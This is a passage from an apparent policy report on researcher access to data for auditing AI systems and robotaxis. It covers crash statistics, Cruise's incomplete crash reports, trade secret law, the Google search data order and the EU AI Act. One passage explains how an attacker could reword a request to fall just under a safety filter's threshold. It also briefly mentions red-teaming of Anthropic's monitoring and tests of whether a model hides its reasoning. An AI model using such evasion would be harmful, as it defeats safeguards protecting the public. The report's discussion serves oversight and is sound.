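Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles is uncertain because chance affects the count of 64 crashes over 50 million miles. The Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of rare, independent events, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 49 to 82 crashes, or 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles. This whole range is far below the human rate.

Estimates from small samples are much less certain. In Austin, Waymo had two such crashes in about 560,000 miles, or 3.6 per million miles, compared with 3.5 for the city's human drivers. The confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from 0.4 to 13, so the result is compatible with Waymo being much safer or much more dangerous than those drivers.

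No Waymo car was in a reported fatal crash during the study period, but the true rate could still be above zero. If that rate is *r* per million miles, the chance of seeing no fatal crash in *n* million miles is *e*^(−*rn*). This chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the upper limit on *r* is about 3/*n*. For 50 million miles, the limit is 0.06 per million miles, or one fatal crash every 17 million miles. Human drivers were involved in about one every 45 million miles, so Waymo's record was compatible with a fatal crash rate almost three times the human rate.

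Waymo would have to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its fatal crash rate was lower than that of human drivers. It passed that distance in 2025, but not without a fatal crash. In January of that year, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Such a crash counts as a fatal crash involving Waymo even though the software did nothing wrong.

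Crash rates cannot be calculated without mileage. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 automated-driving incidents in the federal files for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. This increase does not by itself show that automated driving became more dangerous, because Waymo's driverless mileage roughly tripled between those years and NHTSA changed the reporting threshold halfway through 2025. The study had to extrapolate from incomplete figures to estimate the whole industry's mileage for 2025.

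Comparisons between Tesla's robotaxis and human drivers can depend heavily on estimates. According to Fortune (2026), Electrek estimated that the robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, based on roughly 800,000 miles of paid driving, and called this nearly four times the human rate. The human rate came from Tesla and is a poor match because the robotaxi reports include cars backing into objects at 1 or 2 mph.

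Waymo's reports under the same rules are a better comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* counts 648 Waymo crashes in about 116 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026, or 5.6 per million miles. Electrek's estimate implies about 14 Tesla crashes, or 17.5 per million miles, with an interval of roughly 10 to 29. Tesla's crash rate would then be clearly higher than Waymo's. But if Tesla's cars drove another 800,000 miles without paying passengers, its rate would fall to 8.8, with an interval of 5 to 15, which includes Waymo's rate. Only Tesla knows which figure is right. Most of its robotaxis also carried a safety monitor, who may have prevented some crashes.

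Tesla claimed one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with driver assistance in the third quarter of 2025, but outsiders cannot reproduce this figure from the federal files. In a June letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) alleged "serious statistical problems" in the company's safety data. Mileage-based figures are also generally hard to interpret because people tend to use driver assistance on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile whoever is driving.

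Even when the mileage is known, a company that redacts the software version can hide a dangerous update in an average that looks safe, as in the example of the invented chatbot whose maker replaced its model in June. The auditor also needs the mileage for each version. Even the improvements that Teoh and colleagues propose would not provide this, because they ask for mileage by month, place and type of operation.

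### Comparing crash types without mileage

Researchers can learn something about companies that keep their mileage secret by studying the types of crashes their cars have rather than the number. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) did this for 2,450 incidents from all the operators in the federal files, using a language model to classify each narrative by crash type. Jang then compared the driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes.

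Two differences between automated vehicles and human drivers appeared under every definition tested. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half the share among human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was between a fifth and just over half of the human share. Neither finding shows that automated cars crash less often. A company could have a small share of single-vehicle crashes because its cars rarely hit walls, or because other drivers often run into them.

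How often a type of vehicle is struck from behind can serve as a rough measure of how much it is on the road. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were the striking vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, while for human drivers the ratio is one to one. Robotaxis could also produce this pattern by braking abruptly and causing other drivers to hit them. The IIHS data show little sign of this for Waymo, whose cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, although the sample was too small to rule out no difference.

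Jang also found ways the data can mislead researchers. Those who look for driverless cars by selecting reports with no listed operator get almost only Waymo's reports, because Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, listed a remote operator. Towing is a misleading sign of severity because companies often tow a robotaxi that cannot restart its software after a light bump. Empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes cause injuries.

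The narratives are a weaker source than they appear because the companies write them. In 18% of crashes where an airbag deployed, Jang's method classified the crash as too minor to report to the police because the narrative omitted the airbag, which the company had disclosed in another field. In 26 crashes, the damage indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the language model identified this from the narrative in only seven. Jang attributes this to the way operators frame events. The model itself may have caused some of the errors, but an auditor who relied on the narratives alone would have seriously undercounted the crashes in which the robotaxi hit the other vehicle.

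### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, although employees already knew about it.

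A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video, but that a poor internet connection had interfered with it in several meetings and nobody had pointed out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. In 2024 Cruise accepted a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA, about 1% of the current maximum, and agreed to pay another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over a false report.

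A researcher who downloaded Cruise's original account would have counted one pedestrian collision caused by another driver. The narrative omitted the most important safety failure, the decision to move with a person under the car, and the standard fields have no obvious place for it. The case shows that the threat of penalties was not enough to secure a full account, even of a crash already in the news, although one case does not show how often companies omit such facts.

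NHTSA argues that independent verification would delay reports that the agency wants while the evidence is fresh. The agency could avoid that delay by checking a random sample of reports against video and vehicle logs after they are filed. For now it compares company reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, which works best for crashes that other people have noticed. If a robotaxi clips a parked car on an empty street at night, the company's report may be the only record.

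## When a company may refuse: trade secrets, security and personal data

Companies can black out parts of their US crash reports as confidential business information. European data-access laws also protect trade secrets, the security of a service and the privacy of its users. An auditor's access therefore depends on how much a company must prove before it can withhold data, and on who judges the proof.

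### What counts as a trade secret

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information must meet three conditions to count as a trade secret. It must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot easily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. The company must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

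Machine data fit this definition awkwardly. The University of Luxembourg's *The EU Data Act is Now Applying* (2026) points out that such data are often not "born secret", but a dataset can qualify as a whole even if its individual entries do not. For example, ten million car speed readings sorted by software version might be a secret, even though one car's speed at a given moment hardly is.

A chatbot developer's unpublished rate of harmful answers is harder to classify as a trade secret. The company keeps the figure secret, but much of the figure's commercial value may come from customers not knowing it. The directive does not expressly exclude embarrassing information, but it leaves intact other laws that require companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, in the public interest. To refuse a data request, a company must therefore meet the test in the law that gives access,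 even if the information is a trade secret.

### What the company must show

Under the Digital Services Act, a company that objects to a reasoned request on grounds of confidentiality or security must argue that access would create significant vulnerabilities. Article 40(6) also requires it to propose an alternative, which can be another way of providing the same data or different data that would be sufficient for the research. A company that considers its conversation logs too sensitive to send out could offer access on its own computers, but it cannot simply refuse. The Act does not specify the burden of proof, but in practice the company has to justify its objection, because the request stands unless the coordinator changes it.

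Under the Data Act, the manufacturer first identifies which data are trade secrets and agrees on proportionate safeguards, such as a confidentiality agreement or restricted access, with the owner or the third party receiving the data. If they cannot agree, or if the recipient breaks the agreement, the manufacturer may withhold the secret data or stop sharing them. It may refuse outright only in exceptional circumstances, when it can show with objective evidence that serious economic damage is highly likely despite the safeguards. A refusal can cover only the specific data that meet this test, and a third party may receive only the trade secrets strictly necessary for its agreed purpose.

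The University of Luxembourg describes the result as a conditional safeguard rather than an absolute shield, and reports that some scholars call such information "data secrets" because companies must share it but may still protect it. For researchers, the weak point is the negotiation. A manufacturer must prove likely damage to refuse a request, but it can withhold the data if the two sides fail to reach an agreement. In the hypothetical study of 500 cars, the carmaker might insist that the university analyse brake signals in a specially certified facility that the university cannot afford. The university could complain that this is disproportionate, but it would not have the signals while it waited for a decision.

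In the United States, researchers can use the Freedom of Information Act to request records that a federal agency holds. The Act's fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from someone else. The Supreme Court made this exemption easier to meet in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount each shop received in food stamp payments. The Court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when the business normally keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It rejected an older test that required disclosure to be likely to cause "substantial competitive harm".

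A 2016 amendment still requires the agency to foresee some harm to an interest the exemption protects, and US courts have disagreed about how much this requirement adds. Even so, a carmaker can meet the American test more easily than the Data Act's test for refusal.

| | Digital Services Act (internal data) | Data Act | US Freedom of Information Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for withholding | Significant vulnerability for security or confidential information | Failed safeguards, or serious economic damage that is highly likely | Commercial information that the company keeps private |
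| Who must prove it | In practice, the company | The company | The agency, if the requester sues |
| Who decides | National coordinator | The company at first, then a national authority, dispute body or court | The agency, then a court |
| Time limit | 15 days to object and 15 to decide | "Without undue delay" | Normally 20 working days, though agencies often take longer |
| What the requester may still get | The alternative that the company must propose | The data that are not trade secrets | Any part that the agency can reasonably separate |

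As written, the Digital Services Act gives researchers the strongest position, because a public authority decides within a fixed time and the company must propose an alternative. No company is known to have used this procedure yet. The Data Act lets the manufacturer decide first, so the researcher or the car owner has to start a dispute to have a refusal reviewed.

### A new ground for refusal in the Digital Omnibus

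The proposed Digital Omnibus would add another reason to refuse to share data under the Data Act. A manufacturer could refuse if it showed a high risk that its trade secrets would reach companies in countries with weaker legal protection than the EU, or European companies that those foreign companies control.

Under the current Act, weak protection abroad counts only as part of the evidence that serious economic damage is likely. Under the proposal, the manufacturer would no longer have to prove that such damage is likely. It might then refuse a university that has a foreign-funded laboratory or a partner outside the EU, even if the research could not plausibly cost the manufacturer anything. The manufacturer would still have to justify each refusal, so a general suspicion of foreign researchers should not be enough.

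The new ground for refusal is not yet law. The member states' negotiating position aims, among other things, to protect trade secrets, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the European Parliament paused its talks on the package because of a split in the EPP, its largest political group.

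### Letting a court or authority see the secret

Anyone judging a company's claim of secrecy without seeing the information has to rely largely on the company's description of it. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that she was not creditworthy enough. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, the company that ran the check, how it had reached that result. The company argued that its method was a trade secret.

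The Court ruled that EU data protection law gives people in her position a right to an explanation of how a company actually used their data to produce the result. A complex formula or algorithm is not an adequate explanation, because most people could not understand it. The company may only need to tell the person how different data would have changed the result, for example that they would have passed with two fewer unpaid bills.

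If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled that a country may not deny access to trade secrets as a general rule, as Austrian law largely did.

The ruling helps auditors only indirectly, because the right belongs to the person the decision affects. But an auditor could recruit several hundred people who had failed the same credit check and compare the explanations they received. If many of them learned that a different postcode would have changed the result, the auditor would have good evidence that the system used location, without seeing the algorithm.

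The right also covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it does not extend to ordinary chatbot advice. It may cover some social media feeds. In its September 2026 guidelines on the Digital Services Act, the EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, does not rule out that a recommender system's choice of content for a user is such a decision, notably where the consequences can be serious.

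The Court's procedure would also suit disputes over research data. A company could show the disputed material to the coordinator or the authority that enforces the Data Act, which could check whether a supposed trade secret was already public. American judges can similarly inspect disputed records in private. The Court's ruling makes it harder for a company to argue that showing a secret to a regulator is itself an unacceptable risk, although it does not require this procedure under the Digital Services Act or the Data Act.

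### Personal data

Under the Digital Services Act, privacy matters mainly at the vetting stage. Article 40(5) lets a company request changes afterwards, but privacy is not one of the reasons it lists. A company with a privacy objection would probably have to present it as a threat to confidential information or security.

The EDPB's guidelines have no section on Article 40, so they leave open how to balance privacy against research. Under the guidelines, however, the authorities that enforce the Digital Services Act and data protection law should consult each other when a case involves both laws. A coordinator could therefore ask the data protection authority to assess a company's privacy objection instead of relying on the company's lawyers. This would add a step to an already slow procedure, but a request that both authorities supported would be harder to challenge in court.

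Under the guidelines, if a user chooses a feed that does not rely on profiling, the platform should also stop collecting and processing personal data to profile that user. This protects people who have opted out, but gives auditors less information for comparing them with users of the personalised feed.

Data protection law applies only to data about people who can be identified. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with names replaced by codes are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* (2026), their status depends on whether the recipient could realistically identify someone, given the technical and legal restrictions. Coded records of clicks might therefore fall outside the law once a university held them without the key. The law would probably still cover conversations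 about suicide, because people mention their jobs, families and home towns in them.

The Digital Omnibus could also affect this question. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for replacing names with codes. Clear standards would help universities that now have to make the assessment themselves.

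### Secure rooms, totals and queries

Regulators can often reduce the risk to privacy and trade secrets without denying access. The main options are to let researchers work inside a controlled system, give them only totals, or let them query a database they cannot see. All of these limit what researchers can find out.

Researchers can examine individual records in a secure room or computing environment, but someone checks each table or graph before it leaves. This preserves the most evidence for an audit, since researchers can still read a conversation and see where a safeguard failed. But they may not be able to combine the records with outside data, such as hospital admissions, and they have to wait for someone to approve their results.

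If a company runs the room itself, it could learn from the access logs which version of its model an auditor is studying and prepare a response. It might also fix the fault the auditor is investigating, which would be good for users but could leave the auditor with a system that no longer behaves as it did in the logs being studied. Having a trusted third party run the room would avoid much of this, but someone would have to pay it.

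Keeping data in one well-guarded room can also be safer than distributing many copies. Suppose 50 universities each hold a copy of a dataset, and each has a 1% chance of a leak each year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. A single, equally secure room would have a 1% chance, though a breach there could expose the data for every project at once.

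Totals are easier to share but can hide rare harms. Suppose an AI assistant gives dangerous medical advice to 5,000 people in the EU in one month, and its developer publishes counts only for groups of at least 1,000 people. The developer would publish the EU total. But if an auditor asked for separate figures for two versions of the model in each of the 27 countries, the average group would contain about 93 people. Even Germany, with nearly a fifth of the EU's population, would have fewer than 500 for each version. The developer would suppress every figure, and the auditor could not find out whether the newer model was worse.

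With query access, researchers ask a database for a result, such as the number of refusals last week, without seeing the records. Combining the answers to carefully chosen questions can still expose individuals. If a database reports 41 self-harm conversations in a town and 40 when the question excludes one street, someone who knows that only one user lives on that street learns that this user had a self-harm conversation. To prevent this, the operator can add random noise to each answer, a method known as differential privacy.

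The strength of the protection depends on a number called epsilon. For a simple count in which each person appears at most once, a common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/epsilon. At an epsilon of 0.1, 95% of answers fall within about 30 of the true count. An error of 30 hardly matters if the true count is 4,000, but a true count of 40 could appear as anything from 10 to 70. Each answer also uses part of a fixed privacy budget. With a total budget of 1, an auditor could ask ten questions at this level. Spreading the budget over a hundred questions would raise that margin from 30 to 300. Query access is therefore good for measuring common behaviour but poor for investigating unexpected failures, because that usually takes many questions about a few cases.

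### The order to share Google's search data

Since March 2024, for example, the Digital Markets Act has required Google to share data on searches, rankings, views and clicks with competing search engines, after anonymising the people who searched. Google and the European Commission disagreed for more than two years over how to do this, and in July 2026 the Commission ordered Google to share far more than it had offered.

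Google opened its own data programme the day before the duty began. It included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the full file had around 30 billion rows per quarter and that its data were on average four and a half months old when customers received them.

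The file was large but left out most of what competitors wanted. The rule removed between 90% and 100% of distinct queries, according to the European Commission, and almost nobody used the programme. The removed queries were mostly rare, so they made up 30% to 40% of all searches by volume. Their loss still mattered because a small search engine can already learn what people want when they type "weather" but needs help with unusual questions.

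Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, put the loss at more than 99% of distinct queries. Google initially charged €3 for every 1,000 distinct queries, so a file with a billion of them would have cost €3 million a quarter before any discount. Google defended its filter as a state-of-the-art method and invited its rivals to suggest a better one.

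| | Google's own programme | Commission's order |
|---|---|---|
| Which queries Google shares | Those that at least 30 users typed in exactly the same words | Those made up of common terms, even in a rare combination |
| Location | Country | Small region, if enough users share it |
| Frequency | Once a quarter | Daily, at least seven days after the search |
| Length of access | Up to three years | Up to five years |
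| Price | Based on market value | Based on the cost of sharing, plus a limited return |

### How the anonymisation works

Google must first remove direct identifiers, such as usernames and IP addresses, and the exact time of each search. It then checks the words in each query against a list of terms that more than 50 signed-in users have searched for in the past 13 months. If only 12 people had searched for "vegan bakery Ghent Sunday", Google's old filter would have dropped the query. Under the order it can stay, because many people have searched for each part of it. If someone had added a street address or a phone number, Google would have to drop the whole record. It must also drop the longest queries, about 5% of searches in each language.

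To keep the remaining details from singling anyone out, each user must belong to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. This technique is called k-anonymity. If only 300 people in a region search in Turkish on a tablet, Google must replace the region with a larger area or withhold the data. The European Commission expects 95% of users to be in groups of at least 29,000.

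The order also limits how much Google can reveal about one person's thinking. Google may link related queries, such as a search and its corrected spelling, but never more than three. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* illustrates the danger with AOL, an internet company that published supposedly anonymous search logs in 2006. Journalists identified some users by reading their searches in sequence.

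Recipients must also keep the data in a separate computing environment, and may not combine them with other datasets, try to identify anyone, or use them to train general-purpose AI models. An independent auditor must check their safeguards before they receive the full dataset, again within six months and then every year. To qualify, a search engine needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have operated there for two years or, if newer, have raised more than €50 million.

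The EDPB treated the inclusion of AI chatbots as a reason for particular care. In a letter on the draft, its chair, Talus (2026), wrote that including chatbots could change how companies reuse the data and how easily someone could identify users. Under the final order, before companies release an AI model that uses the data, they must test it to make sure it does not reproduce the data.

### Google's objections and appeal

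Google mainly objects that the method does not protect users. In May 2026, Google scientist Sergei Vassilvitskii said that an internal team posing as attackers had identified people in less than two hours (Carrier Management, 2026). Google has not published how the team did this, as Wolters Kluwer notes, so outsiders cannot check the result. The company also has an interest in keeping the data from its competitors.

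Haunted Lighthouse (2026) reports that Lukasz Olejnik, a privacy researcher with no disclosed ties to Google, and Brave, which runs a competing search engine, agreed with Google that the proposed protection was inadequate.

All of this criticism concerned the April draft, which the Commission then tightened. It raised the minimum group size from 50 to 1,000, removed exact search times and precise measurements of users' screens, and introduced the limit of three linked queries. It also adopted the EDPB's suggestion to give changes to the data a "prominent role" and use contracts only for the remaining risk. Because Google's two-hour test concerned the draft, it does not show that the final method fails, although no public test has shown that the method works.

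Some risk remains because the groups of 1,000 apply to location, device and language, while the text of the query can still be unique. For example, every word in the search "teacher divorce knee surgery Bruges" is common, but a colleague might recognise the person who typed it. Wolters Kluwer replies that a unique query is not the same as an identifiable user, which is true for most searches, including the one about the bakery. The limit on linked queries also means that the colleague could learn at most two more searches from that record, compared with months of searches in the AOL files.

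Google said on 29 September 2026 that it had appealed against the order. Its competition director, Oliver Bethell, said the order would cause "irreversible harm to user privacy", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data*. Google also complains that users have neither been told about the sharing nor agreed to it. *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026), from CIPL, a data policy think tank with corporate members, gives this complaint some support. Its survey found that 71% of users did not know that EU law might require search engines to share such data. Opinion was almost evenly split on whether sharing anonymised data was acceptable, with 35% in favour and 36% against.

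Google has asked the EU's General Court to suspend the order while the case continues, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). No decision on that request appears to be public. Unless the court suspends the order, Google must start sharing data in January 2027. *EU order for Google search data draws concerns technical and political* (Hirst, 2026) reports that the US government had lobbied against the order without success.

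Google could also delay sharing data without winning in court. Wolters Kluwer argues that Google has a strong incentive to delay or to make the data less useful, because a price based on cost earns it almost nothing and helps its rivals. The order offers no temporary access while the parties argue about the price. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), Google may also assess, before sharing anything, whether a recipient poses a serious cybersecurity or data protection risk. Wolters Kluwer considers it inappropriate to leave part of this assessment, the risk from foreign control, to a private company that lacks a government's access to intelligence.

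### What the order would mean for an audit

The order shows that a determined regulator can overrule a company's privacy method, specify the data field by field and limit the price. To do this, the Commission used its own and outside privacy experts, ran several rounds of tests and wrote more than 300 pages of reasons. Even with that effort, nearly three years will have passed between the start of Google's duty and the first delivery under the order. A national coordinator with a small staff could not do this much work for every research application.

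Researchers cannot assume that the same method would be legal for their own projects. Talus warned that it might not transfer easily to different legal or practical circumstances. The method depends partly on contracts required by a binding EU decision, and a university that negotiated its own agreement with a company would not have that legal backing.

The data would also be of limited use for auditing AI. Researchers could use them to study which links people click for common questions, but the filter removes the longest queries, and people often write to AI systems in full sentences. The data also include no search histories, and a researcher could not use chains of three to test whether a chatbot's safeguards weaken by the fortieth message. The protections that make it reasonable to give data to a commercial rival would remove much of what an auditor needs, so giving researchers access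 to complete records in a secure room would be a better model.

### Would disclosure help attackers or rivals?

Companies' strongest argument for refusing data is that a safeguard may stop working once people know how it works. For example, a filter might score each message from 0 to 1 for signs that the user wants to build a weapon, and block anything above 0.7. An attacker who knew the rules and could calculate the score privately could reword a request until it scored 0.69. Without that knowledge, the attacker has to test each version on the live system, where each failure may alert the company or lead to a ban.

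This is a good reason to keep the scoring rules out of publications, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a vetted researcher in a secure room. The researcher could test the filter there and publish only that it missed, say, 12% of dangerous requests. Attackers would learn that the filter is imperfect, which they could find out by using the chatbot. The result would also show the company that it had to improve the filter, much as Anthropic learned of weaknesses when it let a METR employee attack its monitoring.

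The security argument for refusing is stronger where one leak could do severe and lasting damage, as with model weights. Detailed results from testing a model on biological weapons might also show someone seeking to misuse it which requests are worth pursuing. For such material, a coordinator could reasonably let the company's staff run the auditor's tests instead of sharing it. Someone independent should supervise, because the auditor would depend on the company to run the tests correctly.

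Companies have more reason to fear helping rivals under the Data Act than under the Digital Services Act. A car owner can send data to almost any company in the EU, including a competitor, whereas vetted researchers must be independent of commercial interests and may use the data only for the approved project. Tesla raised this fear about its crash data. A rival could not work out how to build a version from how often it crashed, but the figures could still have some competitive value, for instance by showing that a certain combination of sensors was not worth trying.

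Customers and regulators also need performance figures to judge whether a product is safe, so the figures' value to rivals is a poor reason to withhold them from researchers. The Google order similarly separates data from design. Google must give competitors data about searches and clicks, but not its ranking algorithm, and they may not use the data to copy its results systematically. If the Commission can separate the two for direct competitors, a coordinator should be able to do so for a university, which doesn't run a competing search engine.

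## Laws on AI itself, and proposals for researcher access

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that regulate AI directly. Between them, these laws require developers to log events, report incidents and let officials inspect models, so they cover evidence that platform and vehicle laws mostly do not cover. But the information goes mainly to public authorities, and none of the three laws gives independent researchers a right to it.

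The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law on AI. It imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring or policing, and safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the high-risk rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The part of the Omnibus that would amend the Data Act is still under negotiation.

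| Articles | What they provide | Who may see it | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | The maker, the organisation using the system, and regulators on request | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 73 | Reports of serious incidents | National regulators, the AI Office and the Commission | 2 August 2026 |
| 74 | Documentation, datasets and sometimes source code | Regulators | 2 August 2026 |
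| 77 | Information that regulators hold or can obtain | Public bodies that protect fundamental rights | 2 August 2026 |
| 92 | Access to general-purpose models | The AI Office and experts the Commission appoints | 2 August 2026 |

### Logs of high-risk systems

The logging rule, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically for as long as they exist. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes, and help the maker and the organisation using the system to monitor it. The Act lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result.

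For other systems, the maker largely decides what to log. Suppose an employer uses AI to rank job applicants, and the log contains each applicant's score and the date. An auditor who got the applicants' sex from the employer's files could check whether women scored lower than men. If the log left out the software version, the auditor could not tell whether an update had caused any difference.

The AI Act requires makers of AI systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially data protection laws, provide otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The same minimum applies to organisations that use the systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The Digital Services Act's procedure for giving researchers internal data can take 33 weeks, about seven weeks longer than that minimum. Even if the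 AI Act had a similar procedure, companies could lawfully delete the oldest logs before anyone approved a researcher's request.

Many systems will also be exempt. If a company first sells a hiring tool in November 2027, a month before the rules apply, it can keep selling identical copies without following the rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption should matter less for products that change often, although the Act does not specify how large an update must be to count as significant.

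The logging rule does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules. Under the Omnibus, it no longer applies directly to machinery either, including many industrial robots. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, including requirements on logs and incident reports, that apply by August 2028.

### Incident reports that nobody has to publish

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

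*Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) normally gives the maker of a high-risk system 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The maker must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later search for causes. This should stop the maker from replacing a faulty version before anyone can examine it.

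The report goes to the regulator in the country where the incident happened, which notifies the Commission. If the incident may have breached fundamental rights, the regulator also informs the public bodies that protect those rights. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the reports or how much the AI systems are used, so researchers would have neither incident counts like those the US road-safety regulator posts every month nor the usage data needed to turn counts into rates.

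Incident reports are also poorly suited to finding discrimination. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 30% of 5,000 men and 24% of 5,000 equally qualified women. About 300 women lose a place on the shortlist, but no single rejection looks like an incident, so the maker would notice the disparity only if it compared the groups.

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists the reporting duty as in force since 2 August 2026. The duty may have little practical effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the article that determines which systems are high-risk does not apply until then. The exemption for older systems also covers most of the Act, not just the logging rules. A company whose hiring tool caused harm today could therefore argue that it did not have to report it.

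The guidance for companies is late too. The Act required the European Commission to issue it by August 2025, but that November the Commission was still collecting comments on a draft. No final version appears to be public.

Makers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The Act calls these "models with systemic risk", but "systemic risk" has a different meaning in the Digital Services Act. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and said that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, so researchers do not receive them either.

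### What regulators and rights bodies may inspect

The European Commission's *Article 74* lets regulators see all the documentation for a high-risk system and the data its maker used to train, validate and test it. They can obtain the source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements and if tests based on the other material have proved insufficient. They must keep what they receive confidential.

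The Omnibus made the AI Office solely responsible for AI systems that are part of designated services and, with some exceptions, for systems whose maker also built the underlying model. ChatGPT fits both descriptions. The AI Office can order a company to explain its system and to keep data it would otherwise delete, which could preserve conversation logs. It can also appoint outside experts and auditors to help it supervise these systems.

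The AI Office may use the information it collects only to apply the AI Act. According to the preamble, officials can reuse it to enforce the Digital Services Act only if the company agrees. This protects companies from having material they supplied for one investigation used in another, but one part of the Commission could hold evidence about ChatGPT that another part, investigating the same product, could not use without the company's consent.

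Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain information about AI systems when they need it for their work. Under the original text they could request documents from companies, but they now go through the regulator, which must provide the material without undue delay and ask the company for it if necessary. The Omnibus does not affect any powers they have under other laws to ask companies directly.

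A university could offer to help an equality body analyse a hiring tool, but the investigation would be the equality body's, and the confidentiality rules would probably limit what the university could publish. Researchers who find a problem through their own tests can also file a complaint with the authorities, and the AI Office can use its powers in response, but the complaint doesn't give the researchers a right to see what the AI Office finds.

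### Outside experts in official evaluations

Some outside experts can get much deeper access. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model when it has too little information to check whether the model's maker is complying with the Act. It may also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts, including panel members, to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. Article 68 requires these experts to be independent of AI developers.

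The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out how this works. The Commission may demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the servers that run it. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it can match or exceed what the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, so the evaluators would avoid one drawback of a secure room run by the company.

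The Commission chooses the experts, normally through an open call, and may keep a standing list. A company can object that an expert is unqualified or not independent, but it cannot veto the appointment. The experts therefore have much less incentive to soften their criticism than researchers who rely on companies to grant access voluntarily.

However, the independence test could exclude experienced people. The Commission must take into account any contracts an expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have all worked inside or alongside OpenAI under agreements with the company. These agreements do not automatically disqualify them, but the Commission will have to decide how much the agreements should count. If it is very strict, it may be left with evaluators who have never examined a leading model from the inside.

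The experts work for the Commission, which decides what to investigate. They must not disclose confidential information, and the regulation gives them no right to publish. The regulation describes access to the model but does not mention logs of the public's conversations. An expert could use this access to test whether a model hides its reasoning, but would not necessarily learn how often the problem affected users. No evaluation under these powers appears to have become public.

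### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They may redact trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but must describe and justify the redactions.

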